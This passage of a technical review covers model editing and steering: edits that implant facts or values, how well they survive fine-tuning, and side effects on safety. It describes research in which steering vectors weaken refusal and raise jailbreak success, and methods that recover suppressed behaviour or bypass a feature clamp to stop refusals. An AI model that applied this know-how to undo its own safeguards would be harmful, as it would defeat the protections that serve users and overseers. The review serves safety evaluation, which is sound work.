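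*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model acts on a fact inserted into it. The study used AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME and MEMIT, to insert 24 false facts, each into a separate copy of Llama 3.3 70B. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. The edited models were then given tasks where the fact mattered indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect of the false fact, but it rarely produced a belief that carried over to such tasks or survived a challenge. Training on 40,000 synthetic documents usually worked much better, except for the most implausible claims. If an edited baking temperature doesn't affect the code a model writes for an oven, there is little reason to expect an edited judgement of cheating to affect its advice to a student.

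Scoring methods can hide such failures. *Teacher forcing* gives the model the correct earlier words of an answer before scoring the next one, so one mistake can't lead to another. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that every editing method it tested scored lower when the model had to write the whole answer itself. This matters for judgements longer than one token, such as "social rebellion", which one CounterMoral edit assigns to shoplifting.

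### One edit and other moral situations

Huang, Tan and colleagues found much wider effects in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (2025). Their method, Behavior Editing, steers models towards good or harmful conduct. Some edits change what the model says it would do in a situation, and others change its verdict on an act. In one situation, students are discussing who contributed what to a group project. A benevolent edit makes the model credit its teammates, and a malicious one makes it exaggerate its own work.

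The BehaviorBench benchmark has 1,001 scenarios in three tiers. The first tests whether a model recognises that an everyday situation raises a moral question. The second covers judgements where the answer is fairly clear, and the third covers ambiguous dilemmas, such as whether a doctor should end the life of a dying patient who can't speak. Unedited models gave fewer of the expected answers in the higher tiers. The third tier is a doubtful measure of moral accuracy because its answer key counts refusing euthanasia as the good action, and many thoughtful people disagree.

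ROME and a form of fine-tuning that edits only some layers worked well on the situations they targeted, both towards benevolent and towards malicious behaviour, across nine open-weight models. Putting the desired behaviour in the prompt worked less consistently, but it was the only method available for the 20 proprietary models because the others need access to the weights. Proprietary models followed benevolent prompts much more readily than malicious ones. The newer models of the time, Claude 3.7 and OpenAI's o1 and o3, resisted malicious prompts better than Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o. These results measure resistance to instructions and don't show how the proprietary models would respond to weight edits.

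Huang and colleagues then made a single edit and tested the model on other scenarios. Such edits shifted moral accuracy across all three tiers, and editing the weights generally had more effect than changing the prompt. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, questions about justice and virtue were the most sensitive to editing, questions about rules and duties were the least, and questions about everyday morality fell in between.

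### A value reached or an imprecise edit

Huang and colleagues present this spread as evidence that an edit can change a model's overall moral alignment. But they also require an ideal edit to leave the model's behaviour unchanged on every input outside the target, so by their own definition the spread is a failure. An edit can't be both precise in this sense and a broad moral shift, so we need to ask what kind of spread a changed value would produce.

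A changed value should affect the model's answers wherever that value matters. If the group-project edit made the model less honest, it should also change answers about padding a CV or hiding a mistake, and it should affect answers about euthanasia much less. An easier test is whether the edit still holds when the original act is reworded. ROME edits usually failed that test in CounterMoral, so their broader effects in BehaviorBench are hard to explain as a change in values. However, the two benchmarks used different models, and a chat model may have a general habit of giving decent answers that an edit can disturb.

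The accuracy scores can also be misleading. Huang and colleagues balanced the answers, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on two-option questions. An edit that lowers accuracy from 90% to 50% could have made the model indifferent to morality, or made it answer "wrong" every time. A score well below 50% is more informative, because the model has to distinguish good from bad to choose the bad option consistently. A benevolent edit that raises accuracy well above 50% is also more informative, because a fixed answer could not achieve that.

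An edit to one answer could spread to questions with no moral content in common, because questions that share a format and vocabulary may have similar keys. A good control would be an edit of the same size to a morally neutral answer in the same format. If that edit changed moral accuracy just as much, the spread would have nothing to do with values.

There is also evidence for a real shift. A malicious edit could plausibly have the kind of broad effect seen in emergent misalignment. After ROME edits, Llama-3-8B's scores on four tests of knowledge and reasoning also stayed within about 1.2 percentage points of their original level. This makes general damage less likely, but it doesn't rule out a disturbance confined to moral questions. One of the four scores, 99.6% on GSM8K, is hard to believe, because Perin and colleagues measured 77% for the newer Llama-3.1-8B.

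Huang and colleagues' results are consistent with the edit having changed a value, but don't show that it did. To get better evidence, researchers could sort the other scenarios by how closely they relate to the edited one and check whether the effect fades as the scenarios become less related.

### Many small edits from one kind of steering vector

*Steer2Edit* avoids the need for a subject by starting from a steering vector, which comes from many examples of a behaviour. Instead of making one large edit, it makes many small ones to individual attention heads and feed-forward neurons. Each component with weights W gets the update

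ΔW = λv̂k̂ᵀ

Here v̂ is the steering vector for that layer and block, scaled to length 1, so the edit changes the output only along the behaviour's direction. The row k̂ is Wᵀv̂, also scaled to length 1, so the edit acts most strongly on inputs for which the component already writes along that direction. The strength λ depends on a score g, which is the cosine similarity between v̂ and the component's output for its average input:

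λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − ρα, 0) ÷ (ρ(1 − α))

The settings ρ and α control the total amount of editing and how many components stay unedited. With ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.4, the threshold ρα is 0.2 and the divisor is 0.3. A component with g = 0.5 gets λ = 1, one with g = 0.1 gets no edit, and one with g = −0.35 gets λ = −0.5. The rule strengthens components that contribute to the behaviour, weakens those that counteract it, and leaves those with little effect either way unchanged.

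The column and row are parallel to those in directional ablation, and setting λ to −‖Wᵀv̂‖ would ablate the component exactly. A positive λ amplifies the component, as described in the previous section, with the same limit.

*Steer2Edit* compares its weight edits with the best of three run-time steering methods at equal usefulness, measured by average accuracy on mathematics, programming and common-sense questions. The edits did 17.2% better on safety and 9.8% better on truthfulness. The safety score is how often Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct refused harmful requests that included text designed to make them comply. The truthfulness score is how often Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B gave a true answer a higher probability than a plausible false one.

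These are good results for a rule that needs no training, but neither test measures a value. A model can refuse more attacks without judging harm differently. Ranking two ready-made answers is also easier than writing a truthful one, as Kim and Lee's TIES merge showed. The rule also didn't outperform steering in every case, since one steering method balanced safety and usefulness about as well on Mistral.

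The edits for safety and truthfulness were concentrated in a few attention heads, while those that shortened the models' reasoning were spread over feed-forward neurons in many layers. ROME edits feed-forward blocks because Meng and colleagues located facts there. If the same heads matter for truthfulness as a disposition, those blocks may be a poor place to edit it.

### Fact edits after fine-tuning

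Further training can weaken steering edits written into the weights, as refusal showed in the previous section. For rank-one edits and their successors, the evidence comes from facts. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, compared 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. The table gives the success rate of 100 edits before and after fine-tuning on common-sense questions unrelated to the edited facts:

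| Model | MEMIT | MEMIT, then LoRA | MEMIT, then full fine-tuning | AlphaEdit | AlphaEdit, then LoRA | AlphaEdit, then full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 99% | 89% | 98% | 99% | 85% | 99% |
| GPT2-XL | 80% | 58% | 81% | 97% | 68% | 18% |
| Llama 2 7B | 86% | 76% | 23% | 93% | 58% | 22% |

After LoRA, AlphaEdit's success rate fell more than MEMIT's on all three models, with the largest gap on Llama 2. On GPT2-XL, AlphaEdit still ended ahead because it started higher. Full fine-tuning was less predictable. It barely affected the edits on GPT-J but erased most of those on Llama 2, whichever method had made them. The success rate of edits made with MEND, which trains a separate network to compute the weight changes, fell by 18 to 19 percentage points on each of four models after DoRA, a variant of LoRA. Larger batches of edits were usually more fragile. With 10,000 AlphaEdit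 edits on GPT-J, LoRA lowered the success rate from 90% to 50%.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit's edits decay faster because it confines them to directions that existing keys hardly use. ROME's formula favours such directions but doesn't restrict the edit to them. The restriction protects the model's other knowledge. But later training on other subjects doesn't depend on those directions either, so it can weaken the edit without increasing the training error.

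This can't be the whole explanation. When training corrects an error in a matrix, the update is a column times the key of the training example. If every training key were (0, 1), the updates would never change what the matrix does with (1, 0), so an edit stored there would stay intact. An edit can therefore decay only if the new training keys overlap at least slightly with its direction, if training changes the weights in some other way, or if other layers change. For example, training the earlier layers could turn the subject's key from (1, 0) into (0.6, 0.8), so the edit would contribute only 60% as much.

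Changes in other layers seem to undo some edits. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned only the layers they had not edited, the success rate of 100 AlphaEdit edits on Llama 2 fell from 96% to 72%. Fine-tuning only the edited layers lowered it to 66%. They also report that fine-tuning all layers removed fewer edits than fine-tuning either group alone, but their figures conflict. The success rate after fine-tuning all layers is 98% in one comparison and 61% to 66% in another, for apparently the same edits.

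Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared how well edited facts and facts from GPT-2 XL's original training survive fine-tuning. They removed text about both sets of facts from the fine-tuning data so that it could not contradict the edits or refresh the original knowledge. After fine-tuning, the model still knew about 80% of the original facts, almost the same as before, but it generally lost more of the edited ones. ROME and MEMIT edits survived worst when the fine-tuning data was web text, film reviews or answers to instructions. ROME edits survived best when it was short factual statements like those used for editing.

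Fine-tuning only the last few layers preserved edits to early layers as well as original facts. This fits the idea that the key matters, since training later layers can't change the key an earlier matrix receives.

An edit can fade during fine-tuning even if the new answer had a high probability right after the edit, and the old answer doesn't necessarily return. GPT-2 XL originally completed "Windows Mobile 6.5 was developed by" with "Microsoft", at a probability of 26%. A ROME edit raised "Apple" to 99%. After two passes through the fine-tuning data, the most likely answer was "Intel", at 25%, and "Microsoft" was not among the top three.

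Both studies tested edits to facts, not values, and neither Ripa and Davies nor Huang and colleagues report fine-tuning their models after a moral edit. Moral edits could survive fine-tuning less well, because ordinary text is full of moral judgements and would be hard to filter the way Wen and Zhang filtered theirs. If a moral edit fades the way the Windows Mobile edit did, a model edited to call cheating creative might come to call it lazy or clever instead of returning to dishonest.

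## Side effects on safety and usefulness

A developer who steers a model away from flattery will usually check whether flattery went down and whether the model can still answer general-knowledge questions. An edit can pass both checks and still make the model write worse answers or comply with requests it used to refuse. Nearly all the evidence on these side effects comes from steering at run time, but it should also apply to steering that a developer embeds as a bias at the same point in the model.

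### Eight methods on four models

*A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 papers. Of these, 22 aimed to reduce unsafe output or resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. Few of the 27 measured side effects, such as the model refusing harmless requests more often.

The review sorts methods by where they intervene. Input-level methods change the prompt, for example by adding an instruction to put safety first. Internal-level methods change activations or weights. Output-level methods adjust next-token probabilities or make the model revise a draft.

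Si and colleagues then tested eight methods on four models. Two of the methods act on the model's internal activations. Contrastive Activation Addition is the steering recipe described earlier, and Spectral Editing of Activations projects activations towards those from good examples and away from those from bad ones. The researchers left out weight edits on the grounds that these mainly target toxic language, so the comparison provides no direct evidence about task vectors, merging or embedded ablation.

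The table shows two of the internal edits. One is a steering vector built around sycophancy and meant to make answers more truthful, and the other is a spectral edit against social bias. Truthfulness is the share of probability the model gives to true answers on questions about common misconceptions. A judge model scored the written answers from 1 to 10.

| Model | Written answers, unedited | Truthfulness, before and after the vector | Written answers after the vector | Accuracy on the bias test, before and after the bias edit | Written answers after the bias edit |
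|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 8.2 | 66.5% → 66.6% | 1.7 | 86.7% → 89.3% | 5.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7.0 | 48.6% → 51.5% | 3.4 | 46.1% → 48.4% | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5 | 50.0% → 52.6% | 4.8 | 83.7% → 72.6% | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.0 | 58.9% → 62.2% | 6.4 | 94.8% → 90.8% | 1.8 |

Si and colleagues conclude that internal methods are the better choice for truthfulness and bias but often make the model less useful. The loss of usefulness is clear in these figures, but the benefits are small. Truthfulness rose by about 3 points on the Llama models and hardly at all on Mistral, and the bias edit helped only the two older models. ROSE, an output-level method, lowers the probability of words that the model would favour if a prompt invited bad behaviour. It raised truthfulness more, by 3 to 11 points, and lowered scores for written answers by at most about one point, but it made bias worse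 on every model.

Some of the damage may come from the settings, which Si and colleagues largely took from earlier work. A spectral edit for truthfulness lowered the three smaller models' scores on written answers by less than half a point, but the 70-billion-parameter model's score fell to 1.0, the bottom of the scale. Strong steering is known to destroy coherence, so a weaker version of the same edits might have done less damage.

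Multiple-choice tests did not detect the damage. The bias edit raised the 70-billion-parameter model's MMLU score from 63.8% to 72.2%, while the score for its written answers fell from 9.0 to 1.8. The safety scores can also mislead, because Si and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal only if it contained a stock refusal phrase. By that count, the bias edit cut Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 90.5% to 7%, but a model whose written answers score 1.0 may have been producing gibberish rather than dangerous advice.

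Input-level methods also had side effects. A prompt that told the 70-billion-parameter model to put safety first raised its refusal of harmful requests from 88% to 100%, but cut its accuracy on the bias test from 95% to 66% and its MMLU score from 64% to 22%. On Llama 2 7B, Si and colleagues also tried eight combinations of methods from all three levels, and none improved safety, truthfulness and bias at the same time.

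### Harmless vectors that weaken refusal

A vector built without harmful material can still weaken a model's safeguards. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) built one vector to make models more willing to help, using 100 ordinary instructions, each paired with a refusing and a compliant opening. They built another from prompts with and without a request to answer in JSON, a format for structured data. They then gave three steered models 400 undisguised harmful requests.

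The compliance vector raised the share of requests that Llama 3 8B answered harmfully from 2% to 38.5%. The benefit was tiny in comparison, since the unsteered model refused only 2% of harmless prompts. More surprisingly, the JSON vector raised harmful answers from 0% to 11.5% on Llama 2 7B, even though a data format has nothing to do with safety. Both vectors also helped an automated attack that keeps rewriting a request until the model complies. Its success rate on Llama 2 rose from 77% to 89% with the JSON vector and to 95% with the compliance vector.

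Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested steering vectors for personality traits and attitudes on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. On undisguised harmful requests, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. With simple jailbreaks added, the changes ranged from a fall of 50 points to a rise of 57. Steering towards sycophancy, openness or self-awareness (the model showing that it knows it is an AI) generally made attacks more successful. Steering towards cooperation with other AIs or towards opposition to LGBTQ rights made them less successful.

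A fall in attack success is not always an improvement. The vector for opposing LGBTQ rights also made Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests, while the self-awareness vector made them refuse fewer. Both vectors seem to change how readily the models refuse any request, and the content of the trait poorly predicts whether refusals will rise or fall.

Subtracting the sycophancy vector to reduce sycophancy may not make attacks harder, even though the results above suggest it should, because reversing a vector doesn't reliably reverse its effect on safety. *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) found that several kinds of attack on Llama 3.1 8B became more successful whether its vectors were added or subtracted.

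Ordinary safety tests can miss safety losses that appear under jailbreaks. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. In their main comparison, they built the steering vectors with examples or a constraint meant to preserve the refusal of harmful requests. With a mean-difference vector, Llama 3.1 8B's compliance with the harmless requests rose from 84% to 92%. Its safety on harmful requests fell from 97% to 93%, a drop that could be due to chance. When the same harmful requests came with a jailbreak, safety fell from 55% to 27%. Safety under jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations of model and method, by 5 to 30 percentage points.

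Goyal and Daumé found a likely reason in the activations. A jailbreak makes a harmful request look harmless, and the request's activation moves close to those of harmless requests. A vector that pushes harmless-looking requests towards compliance therefore pushes the disguised ones too. Similarly, outside safety, when they steered models to trust a supplied document over their own memory, the models also became easier to mislead with irrelevant text.

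### How much overlap with the refusal direction explains

Li and colleagues attribute the changes in safety to the steering vectors' overlap with the direction that governs refusal. They computed that direction, r, as the average activation for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones, and measured each steering vector's cosine similarity with it. Jailbreak attacks succeeded more often when the vector pointed away from r and less often when it pointed along r. For the type of jailbreak that showed the clearest effect, cosine similarity accounted for 85% to 91% of the variation in how strongly steering changed attack success on five of the six models, but only 2% on the smallest, Qwen2.5 3B.

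To test whether the overlap is the cause, Li and colleagues used directional ablation to remove the component along r from each steering vector. If the overlap were the only cause, steering with the altered vectors would not change attack success. But the average change in attack success shrank by only about 15% to 25% on the five larger models, and by 11% on the smallest. The overlap therefore predicts the change but causes only a small part of it. They suggest that refusal depends on several directions, or that later layers rebuild the removed component. Vectors pointing away from r may also have something else in common, such as a general push towards agreeable answers.

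Xiong and colleagues trace the problem to the first few words of the answer. They compared next-token probabilities with and without steering and found the largest differences at the start, where the model either apologizes or begins to help. Once it has begun to help, it tends to continue. This would explain the JSON result rather well, since an answer that opens with a curly bracket can't open with "Sorry". It is also compatible with Li and colleagues' account, because a refusal direction could work by making an apology the likely opening.

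In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) found that a steering vector's similarity to the refusal direction had little or no correlation with how much the vector changed refusal in Gemma 3 4B (0.01, 0.05 and 0.24 in three versions of the test). They conclude that low similarity is no evidence that a vector is safe.

The two results are less contradictory than they look, because the studies tested different conditions. Li and colleagues measured success under jailbreaks, mostly on models with 7 billion parameters or more, and their method failed on a 3-billion-parameter model. Ong and colleagues measured refusal without jailbreaks on a model close to that smaller size. The similarity may well be informative for larger models under attack. Even then, a developer can't use it to show that a vector is safe, because much of the damage remained after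 Li and colleagues removed the overlap.

### Why perpendicular vectors still interfere

A natural remedy is to make the vectors for different traits perpendicular, so that adding one leaves the others unchanged. At the layer where the developer adds the vector, this works exactly, but later layers can undo it. Suppose v = (1, 0) strengthens behaviour A, w = (0, 1) strengthens behaviour B, and the later layers multiply the activation by this matrix:

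M = [1, 0; 0.5, 1]

Then Mv = (1, 0.5), so steering towards A also strengthens B, even though v and w are perpendicular. But Mw = (0, 1), so steering towards B doesn't change A. Cosine similarity is the same whichever vector comes first, so it can't predict a one-way effect.

Real models show this asymmetry. Ong and colleagues steered Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B towards about 50 behaviours each and had a judge model score 67 behaviours in every answer. When steering towards either of two behaviours affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of pairs. For example, steering Gemma 3 4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, while steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The best similarity measure they tried differed between models and explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

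*Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026) tested whether making steering vectors perpendicular to each other stops steering one Big Five personality trait from changing the others. With the original vectors, Llama 3 8B scored 3.1 points higher on openness, on a five-point scale, when steered towards openness than when steered away from it, but it also scored 3.5 points lower on neuroticism. Making all five vectors exactly perpendicular reduced these differences to 2.9 and 3.0 points, so the unwanted effect was still as large as the intended one. It also reduced the text's fluency score, from 5.0 to about 4.4 when steering towards openness and from 3.8 to about 2.8 when steering away from it.

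*Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that making the personality vectors strictly perpendicular to one another made steering much weaker, probably because it pushed the vectors away from the activations the model normally produces. The openness and extraversion vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.68, so removing what they shared removed a good deal of each.

Interference is sometimes milder. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering towards nervousness also made a model more careless, but the side effect was 18% as large as the main one. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) finds that making vectors perpendicular helps when steering several traits at once, but doesn't eliminate interference. In that paper's data for sycophancy and warmth, hardly any answers were warm without also being sycophantic, and adjusting the vectors can't fully make up for the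 lack of such examples.

### Removing the harmful part of a vector

In August 2026, Li and Kasneci published a method that searches for a better direction to remove from a steering vector than the standard refusal direction. It adjusts a unit vector u by gradient descent and removes the component along u from the steering vector v to get a corrected vector v*. The vector u is chosen to give refusal words a high probability on harmful requests, with limits on how far v* departs from the original steering effect and how much v* increases refusals of harmless requests. The model's weights stay fixed, but finding u requires optimisation, unlike computing a mean difference.

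The tests covered vectors for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. The table gives the average success rate across these behaviours and seven attack settings, with the worst case in brackets.

| Condition | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% (43.5%) | 9.0% (20.6%) | 1.5% (4.7%) |
| Original vector | 35.0% (63.5%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 12.5% (51.2%) |
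| Standard refusal direction removed | 33.6% (61.4%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 10.8% (51.4%) |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% (29.5%) | 7.5% (20.3%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

Removing the standard direction reversed about 45% of the average damage on Qwen 14B but only about 15% on the other two models. The learned direction brought attack success close to or below the unsteered level, and this held for three kinds of attack that Li and Kasneci had not used in the search. The vectors kept 88% of their intended effect on Qwen 14B, and their effect grew slightly on the other two. Refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous rose by at most about 4 percentage points compared with the original vectors.

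Li and Kasneci infer that a steering vector contains a harmful component that can be separated from the useful part. The practical result is strong, but it doesn't quite establish this, because subtracting a component can also add something new. Take v = (2, 0) and u = (0.6, 0.8). Then v·u = 1.2, and

v* = (2, 0) − 1.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.28, −0.96)

The original vector had no component along the second axis, but the corrected one does. If the negative end of that axis promotes refusal, the correction added a push towards refusal rather than removing a push against it. That would explain why attacks on the Qwen models succeeded less often with the corrected vectors than with no steering.

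*STR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), published the following month, changes the model instead of the vector. It replaces one feed-forward block with a block trained to keep refusal intact when the model is steered towards corrigibility. For steering vectors optimised for corrigibility alone, attack success fell from 42% to 14% on Gemma 3 4B and from 35% to 13% on Gemma 3 12B, on requests from datasets held out of training. This is no longer a training-free edit, and a developer has to decide which behaviours to protect before training the block.

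### Forecasting side effects across 67 behaviours

In Ong and colleagues' experiments, steering towards one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average, typically by 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007 points in a small control. A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in these side effects. Vectors that made a model elaborate more also increased initiative and explanation, while vectors that made it terse reduced both.

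To forecast these effects without steering, Ong and colleagues recorded activations during 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary answers per model. From these they learned a matrix W that predicts a later layer's activation from the one where steering would take place. They also learned a vector p for each behaviour that estimates its score from the later activation. The forecast for steering vector v is then

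predicted side effect = (Wv)·p

W would serve as M in the example above, so the forecast can differ between steering A and steering B.

Ong and colleagues tested the method on the tenth of side effects it predicted to be largest. It correctly predicted whether a behaviour would rise or fall 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It was less good at ranking all of a vector's side effects, with a rank correlation between forecast and measurement of 0.27 to 0.39, while repeated measurements would correlate at about 0.8 to 0.9. Knowing which behaviours had changed most under other vectors was more useful than the method's forecasts for predicting which would change most.

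The forecast can therefore help researchers choose what to test, but it cannot replace the tests. The results exclude jailbreaks and cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that Ong and colleagues could recognise reliably from activations. The scores come from a judge model, and in a check on 15 behaviours, one human rater agreed closely with it on only four.

### What a fair specificity test would contain

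Goyal and Daumé divide specificity into general abilities, behaviours close to the target, and the robustness of those nearby behaviours under unusual or hostile prompts. None of the 12 steering methods and benchmarks they reviewed tested this robustness. For an edit against sycophancy, the test of general abilities should include written answers as well as multiple-choice questions, because the spectral edit raised one score and ruined the other.

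Traits closely related to sycophancy include warmth, agreement with true claims and willingness to change one's mind for good reasons. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) treats changing one's mind for good reasons and giving in to unsupported pressure as separate directions, because suppressing one may harm the other. Tests need cases that distinguish these related traits from sycophancy, such as a kind reply to someone whose business plan is bad. Testing only one or two related traits isn't enough. In the robot example, subtracting a task vector spared one skill and nearly destroyed another.

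To test robustness, the developer would repeat these cases with users who insist or mislead, and would test harmful requests both plainly and under several kinds of jailbreak, including some not used to build the edit. The developer has to score harmful answers separately from gibberish, and use a separate set of harmless requests to check whether the model now refuses too much. The results should include the worst case. For example, removing the standard refusal direction on Llama 3.1 8B improved the average slightly, but the worst attack still succeeded 51% of the time.

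The side effects of different edits can be compared fairly only when the edits change their target by about the same amount. In Goyal and Daumé's experiments, the methods that reduced needless refusals the most generally also reduced robustness the most, so a weak edit can seem to change only its target because it changes little overall. Testing random changes of the same size would show how much of the damage would come from any change that large. Some values also shift together for good reason, so the developer should write down the expected shifts before running the test, because any side effect is easy to explain away afterwards.

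A test this broad is practical for a single edit. Ong and colleagues needed about 128,000 answers per model to map all the interactions, but only 1,920 of those were for each steering vector, from 96 prompts at five strengths with four answers per prompt at each strength.

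## Behaviours that return after an edit seemed to remove them

An edit can pass a broad test of side effects and still leave the unwanted behaviour recoverable. Ordinary tests can't distinguish suppression from removal, because the behaviour doesn't appear in either case. To tell them apart, researchers try to bring the behaviour back by fine-tuning the model on related or unrelated data, rounding its weights, searching or changing its activations, or giving it prompts that resemble its original training.

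If a forgotten fact returns in these tests without anyone supplying it, the model must have kept it. Failing to recover a fact is weaker evidence that it is gone, because some other test might have recovered it. Most of the evidence comes from unlearning and other kinds of training, and only a few experiments concern training-free edits.

### One mask that undoes most fact edits

The most direct evidence on training-free edits comes from Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*. They used ROME and MEMIT to insert false facts into three models, for example that Marie Curie discovered krypton instead of radium. They then used 3,000 edits to train a single mask, a list of weights in the edited matrix to set to zero, that would make the old answer more likely than the new one as often as possible. They tested the mask on edits of other facts.

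The mask, which set between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in the edited layer to zero, restored the preference for the old answer in 68% to 82% of these unseen edits, depending on the model and method. Without it, the model preferred the old answer in at most 7% of cases. On a stricter measure, the masked model's top prediction matched the original model's in 60% to 78% of cases. The mask was not trained on the test facts, so zeroing weights could not have added them to the model. Most of the old facts must therefore have survived the edit.

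Holmov and colleagues think the edits work by writing an unusually strong signal into the residual stream. Later layers then attend to it too much and no longer retrieve the original fact. When they applied the mask before editing, the edits' success rate fell from 98% to 38%, which suggests that the edits depend on the masked weights. The evidence for an unusually strong signal is best in GPT-2 XL, where the average probability of the model's answer rose from 4.5% for original facts to 87% for facts edited with ROME. In Llama 3.2 3B, both figures were far below 1%.

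An edit can fade without the original fact reappearing, even if the fact is still recoverable. In the Windows Mobile example, an edit faded during fine-tuning, and the model named Intel instead of returning to Microsoft. This is consistent with the mask result, because the mask was built to restore old answers, while nothing in that fine-tuning favoured the old answer.

An attacker can also sometimes recover a deleted fact from the model's activations. *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (2023) used a rank-one edit to make correct answers unlikely, then gave an attacker 20 guesses per fact. Reading candidate answers from the model's hidden states recovered the fact in 22% or 25% of cases, depending on how the attacker chose the candidates. Rewording the question recovered it in 23%. Most attacks failed, but the edit had looked almost perfect on the original questions.

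These experiments all concern facts. The closest evidence for a disposition comes from Glass and colleagues, who ablated refusal and saw it return after fine-tuning, even though the edit was still in place.

### Recovering a behaviour with the clamp still on

Instead of deleting one direction, a developer can hold a set of interpretable features at fixed values. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, which turns an activation h into a list of features and then tries to rebuild h from the list. The rebuilt version ĥ is never perfect. Clamping changes the chosen features, rebuilds the activation and adds back the part that the autoencoder missed:

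h′ = rebuilt from clamped features + (h − ĥ)

In *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) tested whether a behaviour could return while the clamp was still on. For each prompt, they searched for a small vector that would bring back the model's original answer when added to the clamped activation. They allowed only vectors perpendicular to the directions the clamped features read. For example, if a feature reads the direction (0.6, 0.8), adding (0.8, −0.6) doesn't change its reading, because 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. When the clamp covered several layers, they recalculated the forbidden directions at each step of the search.

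In one experiment, Cui and colleagues used the clamp to suppress knowledge of hazardous biology. They kept only questions that the unclamped model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the answer choices. The clamp made the model answer wrongly in 91 cases, and the added vectors restored the correct answer in 90 of them without any measured change in the clamped features.

In another experiment, the clamp made a model refuse harmful requests that it would otherwise have answered. Only 24 of 520 prompts met the strict conditions for the test. The added vectors stopped the refusal in 23 of the 24, while the clamped features moved by about 13% of their size. On a second set of prompts, they stopped all 43 refusals.

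To find where the recovered behaviour came from, the researchers split each activation change into parts and replayed them separately. The part that the autoencoder could not rebuild restored almost as many answers as the whole change. Changes in the clamped features mostly failed to restore answers, as did changes in the other visible features. The clamp was designed to leave the part that the autoencoder could not rebuild untouched, so the model could still use any information in it.

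This is good evidence that the clamp doesn't block every route to the behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the model had kept the behaviour, because the search optimised for a specified answer. An optimised vector might push a model towards any of the four answer letters, including a wrong one. A useful control would be to search under the same restrictions for a vector that produces a particular wrong answer. If that worked just as often, restoring the right letter would be little evidence of what the model had retained.

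Recovery counts can also be too high. Cui and colleagues warn that an answer without a refusal may still be malformed or unrelated to the original answer. The new answer was close to the unclamped model's for only 15 of the 24 prompts in the first set and 19 of the 43 in the second. Multiple-choice scores have the same weakness, since a model can pick the right letter and then give an explanation that contradicts it. A recovery test for flattery should therefore check that the model writes coherent flattery again, not just that it has stopped being critical.

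The clamp operates at run time and needs a trained autoencoder, so it is not a weight edit. But directional ablation also controls only part of the activation, usually a much smaller part than the clamp does, and researchers could run this test on an ablated model.

### A feature silenced at the output but kept inside

Large models are too complicated for researchers to trace where a suppressed feature goes, so *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) studies networks small enough to follow. Each network compresses 16 features into four numbers, then tries to reconstruct the features from those numbers. In the main experiment, two features, A and B, point in opposite directions along the same axis, and the researchers trained the network to stop outputting B.

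A simplified version shows how B can remain in a model without appearing in its output. B pushes a hidden number h up, and A pushes it down. The output for B is h plus a bias, or zero if that sum is negative. With a bias of 0, a B of size 0.5 gives an output of 0.5, and an A of the same size gives 0. If training lowers the bias to −1, the sums become −0.5 and −1.5, so the output is zero for both. But B's sum is still higher than A's, and restoring the bias to 0 brings B's output back to 0.5.

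The real networks behaved similarly. Samanta and colleagues measured how well the output distinguished inputs with B from inputs without it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppression lowered the score to 0.505, and restoring the one bias raised it to 0.815. The recovery was incomplete, and at a setting that gave about 1% false alarms, the output detected only 35.5% of the inputs that contained B.

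One attempted repair looked successful but failed. Taking the absolute value of the sum makes the output larger, but in the simplified version it gives 0.5 for B and 1.5 for A, so the network reports B when it sees A. The real networks scored 0.159, far worse than guessing. A recovery test therefore needs cases where the behaviour should *not* appear. If a model flatters everyone after retraining, including people who asked for harsh criticism, it may have learned something new.

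Three variations limit how far the main result extends:

- In a network with an extra trainable layer, restoring the bias raised the score only from 0.509 to 0.538, compared with 0.787 before suppression.
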